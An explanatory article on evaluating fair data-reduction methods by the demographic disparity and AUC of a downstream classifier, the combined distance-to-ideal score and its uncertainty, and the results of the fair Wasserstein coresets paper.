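# Measuring the fairness-utility tradeoff of a downstream classifier: demographic disparity, AUC and the combined score

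## Selection rates, AUC and the downstream test

The fairness-utility tradeoff of a classifier is the balance between how evenly it treats groups of people and how well it predicts. A classifier is a program that learns from past records, such as old loan files, to sort new cases into a positive class (grant the loan) and a negative class (refuse it). These records often contain past discrimination, which the classifier tends to reproduce. One remedy is to change the data before training. Some methods replace the real records with synthetic ones, and some repair or reweight the originals. Others shrink a large dataset to a coreset, a small and usually weighted set of examples that represents the whole.

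It is hard to tell from the data alone whether such a method has worked, so researchers train a classifier on the method's output and test it on real people's data. This is called the downstream classifier because it comes after the method under study. Researchers commonly measure its demographic disparity (DD) and its AUC (area under the curve). DD is the gap between the shares of two groups that the classifier labels positive. AUC measures how well the classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones. In *Fair Wasserstein Coresets*, Xiong, Dalmasso and colleagues (2023) applied this test to a method that builds coresets. They also combined the two measurements into one number, the distance from a classifier with no disparity and perfect ranking.

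### From a dataset to two numbers

Xiong and colleagues used three quarters of each real dataset for training and kept the rest for testing. They used their method to turn the training part into a coreset, then trained a small neural network on it. The network's inputs included the protected attribute, which is the label (gender, for example) that defines the groups whose predictions are compared.

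For each held-out person, the network then produces a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means that the positive class is more likely. Anyone whose score is above a threshold gets the positive label. DD is calculated from these labels, and AUC from the scores and the true outcomes. Xiong and colleagues ran the whole procedure ten times with new random splits and averaged the results. Every method used the same split within a run, so no method had an easier test set than the others.

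The test set must contain records of real people. *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families* (Golob, Pentyala and De Cock, 2026) points out that this prevents a generator from scoring well by producing a fairer population than the one it started from.

The choice of downstream classifier also matters a lot. Adult, a standard dataset in this field, contains US census records from 1994, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Three papers report the AUC of a classifier trained directly on the real Adult records, rather than on synthetic data or a coreset. Panagiotou, Ronval and colleagues (2025) report 0.926 in *TABFAIRGDT* with gradient-boosted decision trees, Golob and colleagues report 0.863, and Xiong and colleagues report 0.66 with a neural network. Differences in features and splits may explain some of this spread. Still, an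 AUC of 0.75 on Adult would be poor compared with the decision trees' result but good compared with the network's, so numbers from different papers are not directly comparable even when the dataset and measures are the same.

### Defining the two measures

Demographic parity is the condition that a classifier labels the same share of each group positive. Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024), in *Reranking Individuals*, give the example of hiring, where a model that meets the condition invites equal percentages of male and female applicants to an interview. The share of a group that gets the positive label is the group's selection rate, and DD is the absolute difference between two selection rates. Xiong and colleagues write it as

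DD = |P(h(X, D) = 1 | D = 1) − P(h(X, D) = 1 | D = 0)|

where h is the classifier, D is a protected attribute with two values and X stands for all the other features. A DD of 0 is parity. A DD of 1 means that the classifier selects everyone in one group and no one in the other.

This formula does not use the true outcomes. Those determine the base rate, which is the share of a group whose true label is positive. From the counts that Panagiotou and colleagues give for Adult, the base rate is about 31% for men and 11% for women, so a classifier that predicted every income correctly would have a DD of about 0.20.

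AUC uses the true outcomes. Among all pairs of one truly positive and one truly negative person, it is the share in which the positive person has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. This is the probability that a random positive case outranks a random negative one. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random scores have an AUC of about 0.5. The name is short for "area under the curve", meaning the ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold falls. The area under this curve equals the share of correctly ordered pairs.

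Ten held-out people, five from each group, are enough to show both calculations.

| Score | Group | True label | Label at threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | + | + |
| 0.8 | 1 | + | + |
| 0.7 | 0 | + | + |
| 0.6 | 1 | − | + |
| 0.55 | 1 | + | + |
| 0.45 | 0 | + | − |
| 0.4 | 0 | − | − |
| 0.3 | 1 | − | − |
| 0.2 | 0 | − | − |
| 0.1 | 0 | − | − |

Three of the five people in group 1 are truly positive, as are two of the five in group 0, so the base rates are 0.6 and 0.4. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier selects four people from group 1 and one from group 0, so the selection rates are 0.8 and 0.2, and DD is 0.6. That is three times the 0.2 gap between the base rates, though the classifier makes only two mistakes. It selects a negative person in group 1 who scored 0.6 and misses a positive person in group 0 who scored 0.45.

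The AUC is calculated over the 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of one positive and one negative person. The positive people scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 rank above all five negatives, which gives 15 correct pairs. Those scored 0.55 and 0.45 each rank above every negative except the one at 0.6, which adds 8. The AUC is 23/25, or 0.92.

DD depends on the classifier's scores and the threshold, whereas AUC depends only on how the scores rank people. If every score were halved, the ten people would stay in the same order and the AUC would still be 0.92. But the highest score would be 0.45, so at a threshold of 0.5 the classifier would select nobody and DD would be 0.

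Papers do not always give the threshold. Xiong and colleagues do not state one in describing their experiment, but the most likely value is 0.5. Their network ends in a softmax layer, which converts its outputs into class probabilities that add up to 1. The usual practice is to choose the more probable class, which with two classes is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5.

### Differences and ratios

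One can also compare two selection rates by dividing the lower by the higher, which gives 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, in the ten-person example. US employment regulation uses this ratio in the "four-fifths rule" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), under which federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The rule may not last in its present form. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission is close to withdrawing decades-old guidelines against inadvertent discrimination in hiring, which probably contain the rule.

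A difference and a ratio can put the same two cases in opposite order, above all where positive labels are rare. Panagiotou and colleagues tabulate the outcomes of men and women in Adult and in KDD Census, another set of income records. Their percentages imply the following base rates:

| Dataset | Men | Women | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 31.2% | 11.4% | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| KDD Census | 9.5% | 2.3% | 0.07 | 0.25 |

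Adult is almost three times as unequal as KDD Census when measured by the difference, but KDD Census is more unequal when measured by the ratio. A woman in KDD Census is a quarter as likely as a man to have a high income, yet few people of either sex have one, so the difference between the two percentages must be small.

This matters for DD because some fairness methods also change how many people the classifier selects. Goethals and colleagues compared several such methods on Adult. One labelled 0.5% of people positive and another 39.3%, against a true rate of 23.9%. Women make up about a third of the Adult records. If a classifier selects only 0.5% of everyone, the gap between the selection rates of men and women cannot exceed about 0.015, even if everyone it selects is of the same sex. In that case, the ratio of the two rates would be 0, the worst possible value. A very low DD may therefore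 only mean that the classifier selects very few people.

Xiong and colleagues use a ratio as well, but at an earlier stage and for another purpose. While their method builds a coreset, it has to satisfy a constraint for every group d and every outcome y:

|p(y | d) / p_T(y) − 1| ≤ ε

Here p(y | d) is the weighted share of group d in the coreset that has outcome y, and p_T(y) is a target share, which they take from the outcome rates of the whole original dataset. They ran the method with ε at 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The constraint applies to the labels inside the coreset, whereas DD applies to a classifier's predictions about people outside it. The constraint also compares each group with a common target rather than with the other group.

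If the ten people are treated as a small coreset with equal weights, the groups' positive shares are 0.6 and 0.4 and the overall share is 0.5. Each group's share differs from the 0.5 target by 20%, so the coreset fails even the loosest constraint, ε = 0.1. The method would have to shift weight between positive and negative examples until both shares were between 0.45 and 0.55. The ratio of those limits is 0.82, so a coreset with this target that meets the loosest constraint also passes a four-fifths test on its positive labels.

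None of this determines the DD of the downstream classifier. The network can still pick up differences between the groups from the other features, and the test set comes from the original distribution, which the constraint doesn't change. Xiong and colleagues found lower downstream disparity in their experiments but describe the theoretical connection between ε and downstream fairness as an open question.

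### Other meanings of "demographic disparity"

Amazon SageMaker Clarify, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) tool for finding bias in data and models, uses the name "demographic disparity" for a different metric. AWS's *Conditional Demographic Disparity (CDD)* defines a group's demographic disparity as its share of all rejections minus its share of all acceptances. In its college admissions example, women are 46% of the rejected applicants and 32% of the accepted ones, so their demographic disparity is 0.14. AWS's *Conditional Demographic Disparity in Predicted Labels (CDDPL)* applies the same formula to a model's predictions. Values range from −1 to +1, and a positive value means that the group fares worse.

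In the ten-person example, DD and Clarify's metric agree at a threshold of 0.5 but differ at 0.65. At 0.5, group 0 accounts for four of the five rejections and one of the five acceptances, so Clarify's metric is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, the same as DD. At 0.65, the classifier selects two people from group 1 and one from group 0, so DD is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. Group 0 now accounts for four of the seven rejections and one of the three acceptances, so Clarify's metric is 4/7 − 1/3 ≈ 0.238.

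If a and b are the two groups' shares of the population and s is the overall selection rate, Clarify's metric for the less favoured group equals DD multiplied by ab/(s(1 − s)). The two metrics are therefore zero in the same cases, but the factor between them depends on the selection rate. In the admissions example, where Clarify's metric is 0.14, the difference between men's and women's admission rates is also about 0.14 if the college admits 40% of applicants, but below 0.03 if it admits 5%.

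Clarify reports the quantity that Xiong and colleagues call DD, but as a signed difference and under another name. AWS's *Difference in Positive Proportions in Predicted Labels (DPPL)* describes this metric, and AWS's *Disparate Impact (DI)* describes the ratio of the same two rates. AWS has closed Clarify to new customers, but existing customers can still use it, so its terms remain current.

The term "disparate impact" is also ambiguous, so the only reliable way to tell what a paper means by it is to check the formula. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) uses it for something that doesn't involve selection rates. That paper compares classifiers trained on synthetic survey records with classifiers trained on the real ones, and tests whether some groups lose more AUC than others. A synthetic dataset could have no disparate impact in this sense and still produce a classifier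 with a large DD.

### The pairing in current work

Recent papers on synthetic tabular data pair AUC with some form of parity, though the details vary. Panagiotou and colleagues generate records with decision trees and alter the labels in some branches to weaken the link between outcome and protected attribute. They hold out a third of the real data for testing and report AUC beside the signed difference in selection rates, which they call statistical parity. On Adult, a classifier trained on the real records has an AUC of 0.926 and a difference of 0.178. With their synthetic records, the AUC is 0.906 and the difference is 0.078. Removing more than half the gap while lowering AUC by 0.02 is a good tradeoff on almost any view.

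Nagesh, Bagheri and Rahmani (2026), in *FairDiffuseVQVAE*, prefer the ratio of the lowest group's selection rate to the highest, where 1 is parity. Their generator averages 0.702 over three datasets, which they consider a large improvement on earlier methods, but AUC falls by roughly 0.15. That average would still be below the four-fifths (0.8) threshold.

*Structure Selection for Fairness-Constrained Differentially Private Data Synthesis* (Ghahramanpour and Milani, 2026) runs the same kind of downstream test but pairs AUC with equalized odds rather than demographic parity. Equalized odds compares the groups' true positive and false positive rates, so unlike DD, it requires the true labels.

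Golob and colleagues cut the causal links between protected attribute and outcome inside ten generators, then measured AUC and parity, defined as the absolute difference in selection rates. They did 2,640 runs on Adult and on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending. When there was more than one protected attribute, they reported the largest gap. In their example, a classifier that predicts a high income for 50% of men and 17% of women has a gap of 0.33.

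Their results also show why neither number is much use alone. One generator uses TabPFN, a pretrained model for tabular data. On Adult, the strictest set of cuts reduced its gap from 0.200 to 0.056, but the AUC fell from 0.846 to 0.489, slightly worse than random scores. To avoid a similar problem when pooling results by type of generator, Golob and colleagues left out runs in which the downstream classifier had an AUC of 0.6 or less before any cuts, because a classifier that has learned almost nothing may have no disparity left to remove.

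## The case for one distance score

Methods that lower DD often lower AUC as well, so separate DD and AUC columns may not show which method is better. In *Balancing out Bias*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) combine fairness and performance in a single score for this reason, noting that typically no one method is best on both.

Researchers also have to choose between versions of the same method. Xiong and colleagues built coresets of three sizes with each method and reported only the size with the best tradeoff. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2022), in *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, used a combined score for early stopping, which ends training once a model no longer improves. Early stopping needs a rule for whether a model has improved when its fairness rises and its performance falls.

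### Calculating the score

Suppose that a chart shows DD on the horizontal axis and AUC on the vertical axis. A classifier with no disparity and perfect ranking would be at (0, 1), the ideal point. Any other classifier lies to the right of that point by its DD, below it by 1 − AUC, or both. These two lengths are the short sides of a right triangle, so by Pythagoras' theorem the straight-line distance to the ideal point is

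t = √((1 − AUC)² + DD²)

Xiong and colleagues use this distance score, and lower is better. In the ten-person example, AUC is 0.92 and DD is 0.6 at a threshold of 0.5, so t = √(0.08² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.605. Almost all of this comes from DD, so a perfect ranking with the same DD would lower t only to 0.6.

The score is most useful when one classifier has the better AUC and another has the better DD. In the Adult examples described earlier, Panagiotou and colleagues' synthetic training records and Golob and colleagues' strictest causal cuts to the training data each lowered both DD and AUC.

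| Training data | AUC | DD | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panagiotou and colleagues: real records | 0.926 | 0.178 | 0.193 |
| Panagiotou and colleagues: synthetic records | 0.906 | 0.078 | 0.122 |
| Golob and colleagues: TabPFN, no cuts | 0.846 | 0.200 | 0.252 |
| Golob and colleagues: TabPFN, strictest cuts | 0.489 | 0.056 | 0.514 |

The first change lowers AUC slightly and DD a lot, and t falls by more than a third. The second leaves a classifier that ranks people no better than chance, and t doubles. Most people would probably also consider the first change an improvement and the second a change for the worse.

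### The error formula

Xiong and colleagues' ten runs of each method gave them an average and a standard deviation for both measures. They calculate t from the two averages and attach this uncertainty to it:

Δt = √((DD/t × ΔDD)² + ((AUC − 1)/t × ΔAUC)²)

ΔDD and ΔAUC are the standard deviations of DD and AUC. The factor DD/t is the slope of t with respect to DD, so a small rise in DD raises t by DD/t times as much. The factor (AUC − 1)/t is the slope with respect to AUC, and it is negative because a higher AUC lowers t. Multiplying each slope by its standard deviation gives the spread in t from that measure alone. The formula squares the two spreads, adds them and takes the square root, which is how independent errors combine.

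The squares of the two slopes always add up to 1, so Δt always lies between ΔDD and ΔAUC, and the measure further from its ideal value has more influence on Δt.

Fairlet K-Medoids, a rival fair clustering method that Xiong and colleagues tested, is an example. On a dataset about violent crime in US communities, it had a DD of 0.24 ± 0.16 and an AUC of 0.86 ± 0.04. The distance is √(0.14² + 0.24²) ≈ 0.28, and the slopes are about 0.86 for DD and −0.50 for AUC. DD contributes 0.86 × 0.16 ≈ 0.138 to the uncertainty, and AUC contributes 0.50 × 0.04 = 0.020. Combining these in quadrature gives 0.14, which matches the 0.28 ± 0.14 that Xiong and colleagues report.

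But errors in DD and AUC are unlikely to be independent, because both measures come from the same classifier's scores for the same people. Without that assumption, the formula has a third term under the root:

2 × (DD/t) × ((AUC − 1)/t) × Cov(DD, AUC)

The covariance, Cov(DD, AUC), is positive if runs with a higher DD also tend to have a higher AUC. Because the slope for AUC is negative, the true uncertainty is smaller than the formula's value when the covariance is positive and larger when it is negative. In the crime example, the uncertainty could be between 0.12 and 0.16.

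Xiong and colleagues describe one way the two measures can fall together. On Adult and on a German credit dataset, the network sometimes gave everyone the same label, so DD was 0 and performance was very poor. In such cases, Δt is probably somewhat too large.

Xiong and colleagues also report the score of the averages, which can differ from the average of the scores. Suppose one run of a method has an AUC of 0.9 and a DD of 0.3, and another has an AUC of 0.5 and a DD of 0. Their distance scores are 0.316 and 0.5, which average 0.408. But the average AUC of 0.7 and average DD of 0.15 give a score of only 0.335, not much worse than the first run's. The score of the averages can never be higher than the average of the scores, and the gap tends to be widest for unstable methods, so calculating t this way favours them.

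Finally, Δt describes how much single runs vary, not the error of the ten-run average. If the runs were independent, that error would be smaller than Δt by a factor of √10, or about 0.04 instead of 0.14 in the crime example. The actual error is probably larger than 0.04, because all ten runs reuse the same dataset.

### Why a better model always has a lower score

The main mathematical merit of the distance score is that it never contradicts a clear-cut comparison. Suppose that model A is at least as good as model B on both measures and better on one. Then

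1 − AUC(A) ≤ 1 − AUC(B) and DD(A) ≤ DD(B)

and at least one of these is a strict inequality. None of the four quantities can be negative, so squaring them preserves their order. The sum of squares is therefore smaller for A than for B, and so is its square root. Hence t(A) < t(B).

Economists call a change like the one from B to A a Pareto improvement. A model is on the Pareto frontier if no other model is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The model with the lowest t must be on this frontier, because any model that improved on it in this way would have a lower t. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023), in *Fair Enough*, name this property as a notable advantage of distance scores.

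In the ten-person example, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.65 is a Pareto improvement. It lowers DD from 0.6 to 0.2 and leaves AUC at 0.92, so t falls from 0.605 to 0.215.

The proof depends on the fact that no classifier can do better than the ideal point on either measure. AUC cannot exceed 1 and DD cannot fall below 0, so every improvement brings a classifier closer to (0, 1). If the ideal AUC were 0.8 instead, a classifier whose AUC rose from 0.8 to 0.9 would move away from the ideal point and get a worse score.

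A lower t does not always mean a Pareto improvement. Panagiotou and colleagues' synthetic records give a lower t than the real ones but also a lower AUC. In cases like this, another reasonable formula might reverse the ranking.

### Distance compared with subtraction

Subtracting DD from AUC also gives a single number, and this difference has the same Pareto property because it rises whenever AUC rises or DD falls. The property is therefore a reason to prefer a combined score to two separate columns, but not to prefer the distance to other combined scores.

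What sets the distance apart is how it treats compromises. Take three hypothetical models, all of them on the Pareto frontier:

| Model | AUC | DD | AUC − DD | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.403 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.333 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.403 |

B ranks last by subtraction but first by distance, and no choice of weights for AUC and DD in the subtraction would put it first. B beats A only if a point of AUC counts for less than 0.9 points of DD, and it beats C only if a point of AUC counts for more than about 1.13 points of DD, so it can't beat both.

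The distance can select the compromise model because, with squaring, one large shortfall adds more to the distance than two medium ones with the same total. This helps anyone who wants a model that is reasonably good on both measures. Someone who prefers the accurate A or the fair C to a compromise has no reason to prefer the distance.

### From optimal trajectories to fairness research

The idea comes from multi-objective optimisation, the study of how to choose when several goals conflict. Han and colleagues trace it to Salukvadze's *Optimization of vector functionals. I. The programming of optimal trajectories* (1971). The approach starts from a "utopia point", where every goal has its best value. Usually no available option reaches that point, so one chooses the closest option, called the "compromise solution". Yu and Leitmann tried to clarify the assumptions behind this choice in *Compromise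 Solutions, Domination Structures, and Salukvadze's Solution* (1974).

In *Balancing out Bias*, Han and colleagues applied the idea to language classifiers under the name "distance to the optimum" (DTO). They used different measures from Xiong and colleagues. They measured performance by accuracy, the share of cases the classifier labels correctly, and unfairness by the gap between the groups' true positive rates, combined over all the classes.

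Fairness is calculated as 1 minus the gap, so higher is better. Each model's accuracy and fairness are then each divided by the highest value of that measure among the models compared on the dataset. The score is the distance from the resulting pair of values to (1, 1).

The worked example is a model that predicts the sentiment of tweets. The protected attribute is the author's race, inferred from dialect. Dividing the model's accuracy of 74.5% by the best accuracy, 74.9%, gives 0.995. Dividing its fairness of 81.5% by the best fairness, 92.9%, gives 0.877. The DTO is √(0.005² + 0.123²) ≈ 0.123. The best accuracy and the best fairness come from two different models, so no existing model is at the utopia point.

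Their results on a second task show why they wanted such a score. The classifier has to predict a person's occupation from a short biography, and the gap is between men and women:

| Method | Accuracy | Gap | DTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 82.3% | 16.0% | 0.110 |
| Adversarial training | 81.1% | 12.7% | 0.077 |
| Downsampling | 79.4% | 9.7% | 0.057 |
| Reweighting | 74.7% | 7.4% | 0.095 |
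| Nullspace projection | 70.5% | 6.7% | 0.145 |

Each row has a lower accuracy and a smaller gap than the row above, so none of the five methods is a Pareto improvement on another. Downsampling, which removes biographies until each occupation has as many men as women, has the best DTO. It closes much of the gap and loses about three points of accuracy, whereas the last two methods lose far more accuracy to narrow the gap slightly further.

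### Normalising by the best observed results

A drawback of dividing by the best results is that a model's DTO depends on which other models are in the comparison. The uncorrected biography classifier has a DTO of 0.110 in the table above but 0.093 in another table of the same paper, although its accuracy and gap are the same in both. The second table covers fewer methods, and its best fairness is 92.6%, compared with 94.4% in the full set of results, so the uncorrected model is closer to the best.

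Even the order of two methods can change depending on which other methods are in the comparison. In the smaller table, a method that gives men and women equal total weight in training has an accuracy of 82.3% and a gap of 15.6%. Its DTO is 0.089, slightly better than the 0.092 of a method that gives equal weight to every combination of gender and occupation. If the reference were the best results of the full set, the scores would be 0.106 and 0.095, and the second method would rank higher.

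The distance score of Xiong and colleagues avoids this problem because its ideal point is always a DD of 0 and an AUC of 1, so adding or removing a method doesn't change any other method's t. But in *Fair Enough*, Han and colleagues recommend normalisation when measures have different scales, because the straight-line distance is then a poor guide to how close a model is to the ideal. AUC and DD both run from 0 to 1, but a difference of 0.1 from the ideal in one is not necessarily equivalent to a difference of 0.1 in the other.

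DTO now exists in both forms. The scores in *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness* match the distance from perfect accuracy and perfect fairness, without division by the best results. For example, its uncorrected tweet classifier has an accuracy of 72.30%, a fairness of 61.19% and a reported DTO of 47.68, which is √(27.70² + 38.81²). *Fair Enough* also uses a fixed point of (1, 1) for its main comparison. This distance is constructed in the same way as t, with accuracy in place of AUC and the gap in true positive rates in place of DD.

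*Balancing the Scales* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2024) returned to using the best values among the evaluated models as the ideal point. DTOs from different papers are therefore comparable only if they use the same ideal point.

### Use as a selection rule

Later papers use DTO to choose models as well as to report results. In *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*, Han, Shen and colleagues (2022) compared eight methods for reducing bias while varying the balance of classes and groups in the training data, which meant training and selecting models again for each balance. They selected models by their DTO on development data and described the score as a "single figure of merit". They found that no method was best under all conditions.

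Eshuijs and colleagues trained classifiers by reinforcement learning, with larger rewards or penalties for groups that were rare within a class. They used DTO to pick the best model across all training stages and settings. Like Xiong and colleagues, they calculated the final score from averaged results, in their case over five runs, rather than averaging each run's score.

### What its proponents concede

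*Fair Enough* defends DTO but also lists its limits. A key limit, according to Han and colleagues, is that the score applies to a single model. Most fairness methods have a setting that controls how much performance they give up for fairness, and each value of that setting produces a different model. Researchers must pick one of these models before they can measure its distance, and Han and colleagues found that the rule for picking it could decide which method came out best.

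They also concede that DTO gives neither performance nor fairness preference, though one may matter more depending on the task. They point to a common remedy in multi-objective optimisation, giving each goal a weight. The proof above still works with any positive weights, so the model with the lowest weighted score is also on the Pareto frontier.

The weights affect which model has the lowest score, t. Among the three hypothetical models, B has the lowest t when both squared terms count equally, C does when the DD term counts four times as much as the AUC term, and A does when the AUC term counts four times as much as the DD term.

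## What the coreset experiment found

Xiong and colleagues used the distance score to compare their own method, fair Wasserstein coresets (FWC), with seven other ways of shrinking a dataset. FWC had the best score on three of four datasets, but none of the other methods is designed to equalise the groups' outcome rates. When Xiong and colleagues added a separate fairness correction to the other methods, FWC remained the best on only one dataset.

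### How the method builds a coreset

An FWC coreset consists of synthetic, weighted records that together should resemble the original data as closely as possible, as measured by the Wasserstein distance. If each record is a pile of earth whose size is its weight, this distance is the least work needed to turn one dataset's piles into the other's, where work is the amount of earth moved times how far it moves.

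The coreset must also satisfy the constraint described earlier, which keeps each group's share of each outcome within a tolerance ε of a target. On Adult, the target for high incomes is about 24%. Even at the loosest tolerance, ε = 0.1, high earners must make up between 21.5% and 26.3% of the women in the coreset, compared with 11% in the original data.

Xiong and colleagues fix the group and outcome of every coreset record in advance, in roughly the original proportions. The method then repeats two steps until nothing changes:

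1. It assigns the original records to coreset records, choosing the assignment with the lowest total distance that satisfies the constraint. The more original records a coreset record receives, the higher its weight.
2. It moves each coreset record to the centre of the original records it has received. In the main experiments, the centre is the median of each feature.

Without the constraint, the method would assign every original record to the nearest coreset record, making it almost the same as Lloyd's algorithm, a standard clustering method. The constraint forces it to assign some records to coreset records that are farther away. The Adult dataset has too few high-income women to satisfy the constraint, so the method has to assign some low-income women or high-income men to coreset records that represent high-income women.

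The first step uses an algorithm from *FairWASP* (2023), an earlier method by the same group. FairWASP keeps the real records and gives each a whole-number weight, in effect deleting some and duplicating others. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes the coresets as extending this approach to synthetic samples. The extension is fairly fast. In a test on artificial data, building a 250-record coreset took about 17 minutes for a dataset of 100,000 records and nearly 14 hours for a million.

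There is also a theoretical reason to keep the coreset close to the original data. For networks like the one in the experiment, Xiong and colleagues prove that a network's average outputs on the coreset and the original data differ by at most a constant times the Wasserstein distance. This bound compares the same network's outputs on two sets of inputs, so it doesn't guarantee that a network trained on the coreset will rank people well or select the two groups at similar rates.

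### Datasets and rivals

The experiment used four datasets that are common in fairness research:

| Dataset | Records | Groups | Positive outcome | Coreset sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | about 49,000 people | men, women | income above $50,000 | 0.5%, 1%, 2% |
| German Credit | 1,000 credit decisions | men, women | credit approved | 5%, 10%, 20% |
| Communities and Crime | about 2,000 US communities | Black share of population above or below the median | violent crime above the mean | 5%, 10%, 20% |
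| Drug | 1,885 people | men, women | has used cannabis | 5%, 10%, 20% |

German Credit is the only dataset in which the positive label is something a person applies for. In Communities and Crime, the positive label marks a whole community as violent, so the group with the higher selection rate is probably worse off. DD has the same value whether the positive label is desirable or harmful.

The simplest comparison method is uniform subsampling, which picks records at random. K-means, k-medoids and K-Median coresets select representative records without regard to fairness. Two versions of Fairlet clustering require each cluster to have the same mix of groups as the full data, and individually fair coresets require every original record to have a representative nearby. Fairlet has no results on Adult because it needed more than the available 32 GB of memory.

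According to *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (2026), work on fairness-aware coresets has mainly concerned clustering, so most of these methods were not meant for training classifiers. A method that constrains outcome rates should have an advantage over them on demographic disparity.

The downstream classifier was a network with one hidden layer, apparently of 20 units. Xiong and colleagues held back a tenth of the training data to decide when to stop training. They averaged ten runs and reported only the best of the three sizes for each method.

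### Results without a correction

FWC generally stayed closest to the original data. On Adult, its Wasserstein distance at the smallest coreset size was less than half that of any other method. The exception was German Credit, where other methods came closer at two of the three sizes. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the dataset's many discrete features make the optimisation imprecise.

Some of these distances are probably listed under the wrong coreset size. A larger coreset should be able to match the data more closely, yet on Communities and Crime the distance for ε = 0.01 rises with size, from 1.65 to 1.76 to 1.89. Xiong and colleagues attribute such cases to the fairness constraint. But the other two tolerances have almost the same three distances in a different order (1.87, 1.66 and 1.72 for ε = 0.05, and 1.70, 1.85 and 1.62 for ε = 0.1). The same pattern appears on German Credit and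 Drug, which suggests that the sizes were mixed up. On Adult, the distance falls with size at every tolerance, as expected.

The downstream results for FWC and four of the rivals were as follows. Each cell gives DD, AUC and t:

| Method | Adult | German Credit | Crime | Drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FWC, ε = 0.01 | 0.02 / 0.67 / 0.33 | 0.03 / 0.67 / 0.33 | 0.13 / 0.83 / 0.22 | 0.05 / 0.79 / 0.21 |
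| FWC, ε = 0.05 | 0.07 / 0.75 / 0.26 | 0.02 / 0.64 / 0.36 | 0.15 / 0.84 / 0.22 | 0.06 / 0.80 / 0.21 |
| FWC, ε = 0.1 | 0.06 / 0.70 / 0.30 | 0.03 / 0.66 / 0.34 | 0.16 / 0.85 / 0.22 | 0.08 / 0.80 / 0.21 |
| Individually fair coresets | 0.08 / 0.73 / 0.28 | 0.05 / 0.65 / 0.35 | 0.39 / 0.88 / 0.40 | 0.21 / 0.81 / 0.28 |
| K-Median coresets | 0.12 / 0.72 / 0.30 | 0.07 / 0.66 / 0.35 | 0.45 / 0.91 / 0.46 | 0.16 / 0.76 / 0.29 |
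| K-medoids | 0.08 / 0.71 / 0.30 | 0.05 / 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.28 / 0.88 / 0.30 | 0.12 / 0.80 / 0.23 |
| Uniform subsampling | 0.12 / 0.71 / 0.31 | 0.07 / 0.69 / 0.31 | 0.45 / 0.89 / 0.46 | 0.14 / 0.78 / 0.26 |

FWC's strongest result is on Crime. Its strictest version has a DD of 0.13, compared with 0.45 for K-Median coresets, and less than half their distance score, but its AUC is also lower, at 0.83 compared with 0.91. All three versions of FWC have a lower AUC on Crime than any of the seven rivals, so their lead there comes entirely from lower disparity. FWC's success is more clear-cut on Drug, where it has much lower disparity at nearly the same AUC as the best rivals.

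The other two datasets are less favourable to FWC. On German Credit, a random sample has the best score, 0.31 against 0.33 for the best version of FWC. On Adult, one version of FWC comes first with 0.26, but the strictest version, at 0.33, ties with k-means for last place. These gaps are small compared with the standard deviations of about 0.1. The network also does poorly on Adult, with a lower AUC after training on the full data than on most of the coresets.

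The results on Crime and Drug also give some evidence that the tolerance works as intended. As ε rises from 0.01 to 0.1, DD rises from 0.13 to 0.16 on Crime and from 0.05 to 0.08 on Drug. AUC also rises slightly, and t stays the same to two decimal places. The results on Adult and German Credit don't follow this pattern.

### Results after correcting the rivals

Xiong and colleagues then repeated the comparison after applying a fairness pre-processing technique by Kamiran and Calders to the competing methods' output. They did not apply it to FWC, which already has a fairness constraint. This is a better test of whether the constraint needs to be part of the coreset method, because anyone could build an ordinary coreset and correct it afterwards.

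| Dataset | Best FWC score | Best uncorrected rival | Best corrected rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.26 | 0.28 (individually fair coresets) | 0.30 (k-medoids) |
| German Credit | 0.33 | 0.31 (uniform subsampling) | 0.33 (uniform subsampling) |
| Crime | 0.22 | 0.28 (Fairlet K-Medoids) | 0.20 (k-medoids) |
| Drug | 0.21 | 0.23 (k-medoids) | 0.21 (three methods) |

On Crime, the correction lowers the competing methods' average score from 0.39 to 0.25, which removes most of FWC's lead, and k-medoids now scores better than FWC. K-medoids has a DD of 0.12 and an AUC of 0.85, so it is at least as good as every version of FWC on both measures. On Drug, corrected k-means, Fairlet K-Means and individually fair coresets match FWC.

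The results differ on Adult, where the correction roughly halves the rivals' average DD but also tends to lower their AUC, and no rival's score improves. For example, the AUC of individually fair coresets falls from 0.73 to 0.68, which worsens their score from 0.28 to 0.33. FWC's lead therefore grows, though it is still within the noise.

The case for FWC is much weaker when the methods it is compared with are corrected. FWC remains competitive on all four datasets without the inconvenience of a second step, but an ordinary coreset with a standard correction often does about as well.

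### The 53% and 18% reductions

Xiong and colleagues report that FWC reduced disparity by an average of 53% without the correction and 18% with it, compared with all the rivals across all the datasets. They don't say exactly how they weighted the comparisons in these averages, and they had not released their code when the paper was published.

A simple way to approximate the figures is to average DD over the three versions of FWC, do the same for the rivals, and compare the two averages on each dataset:

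| Dataset | FWC | Uncorrected rivals | FWC's DD relative to theirs | Corrected rivals | FWC's DD relative to theirs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.050 | 0.096 | 48% lower | 0.048 | 4% higher |
| German Credit | 0.027 | 0.041 | 36% lower | 0.024 | 10% higher |
| Crime | 0.147 | 0.370 | 60% lower | 0.197 | 26% lower |
| Drug | 0.063 | 0.149 | 57% lower | 0.093 | 32% lower |

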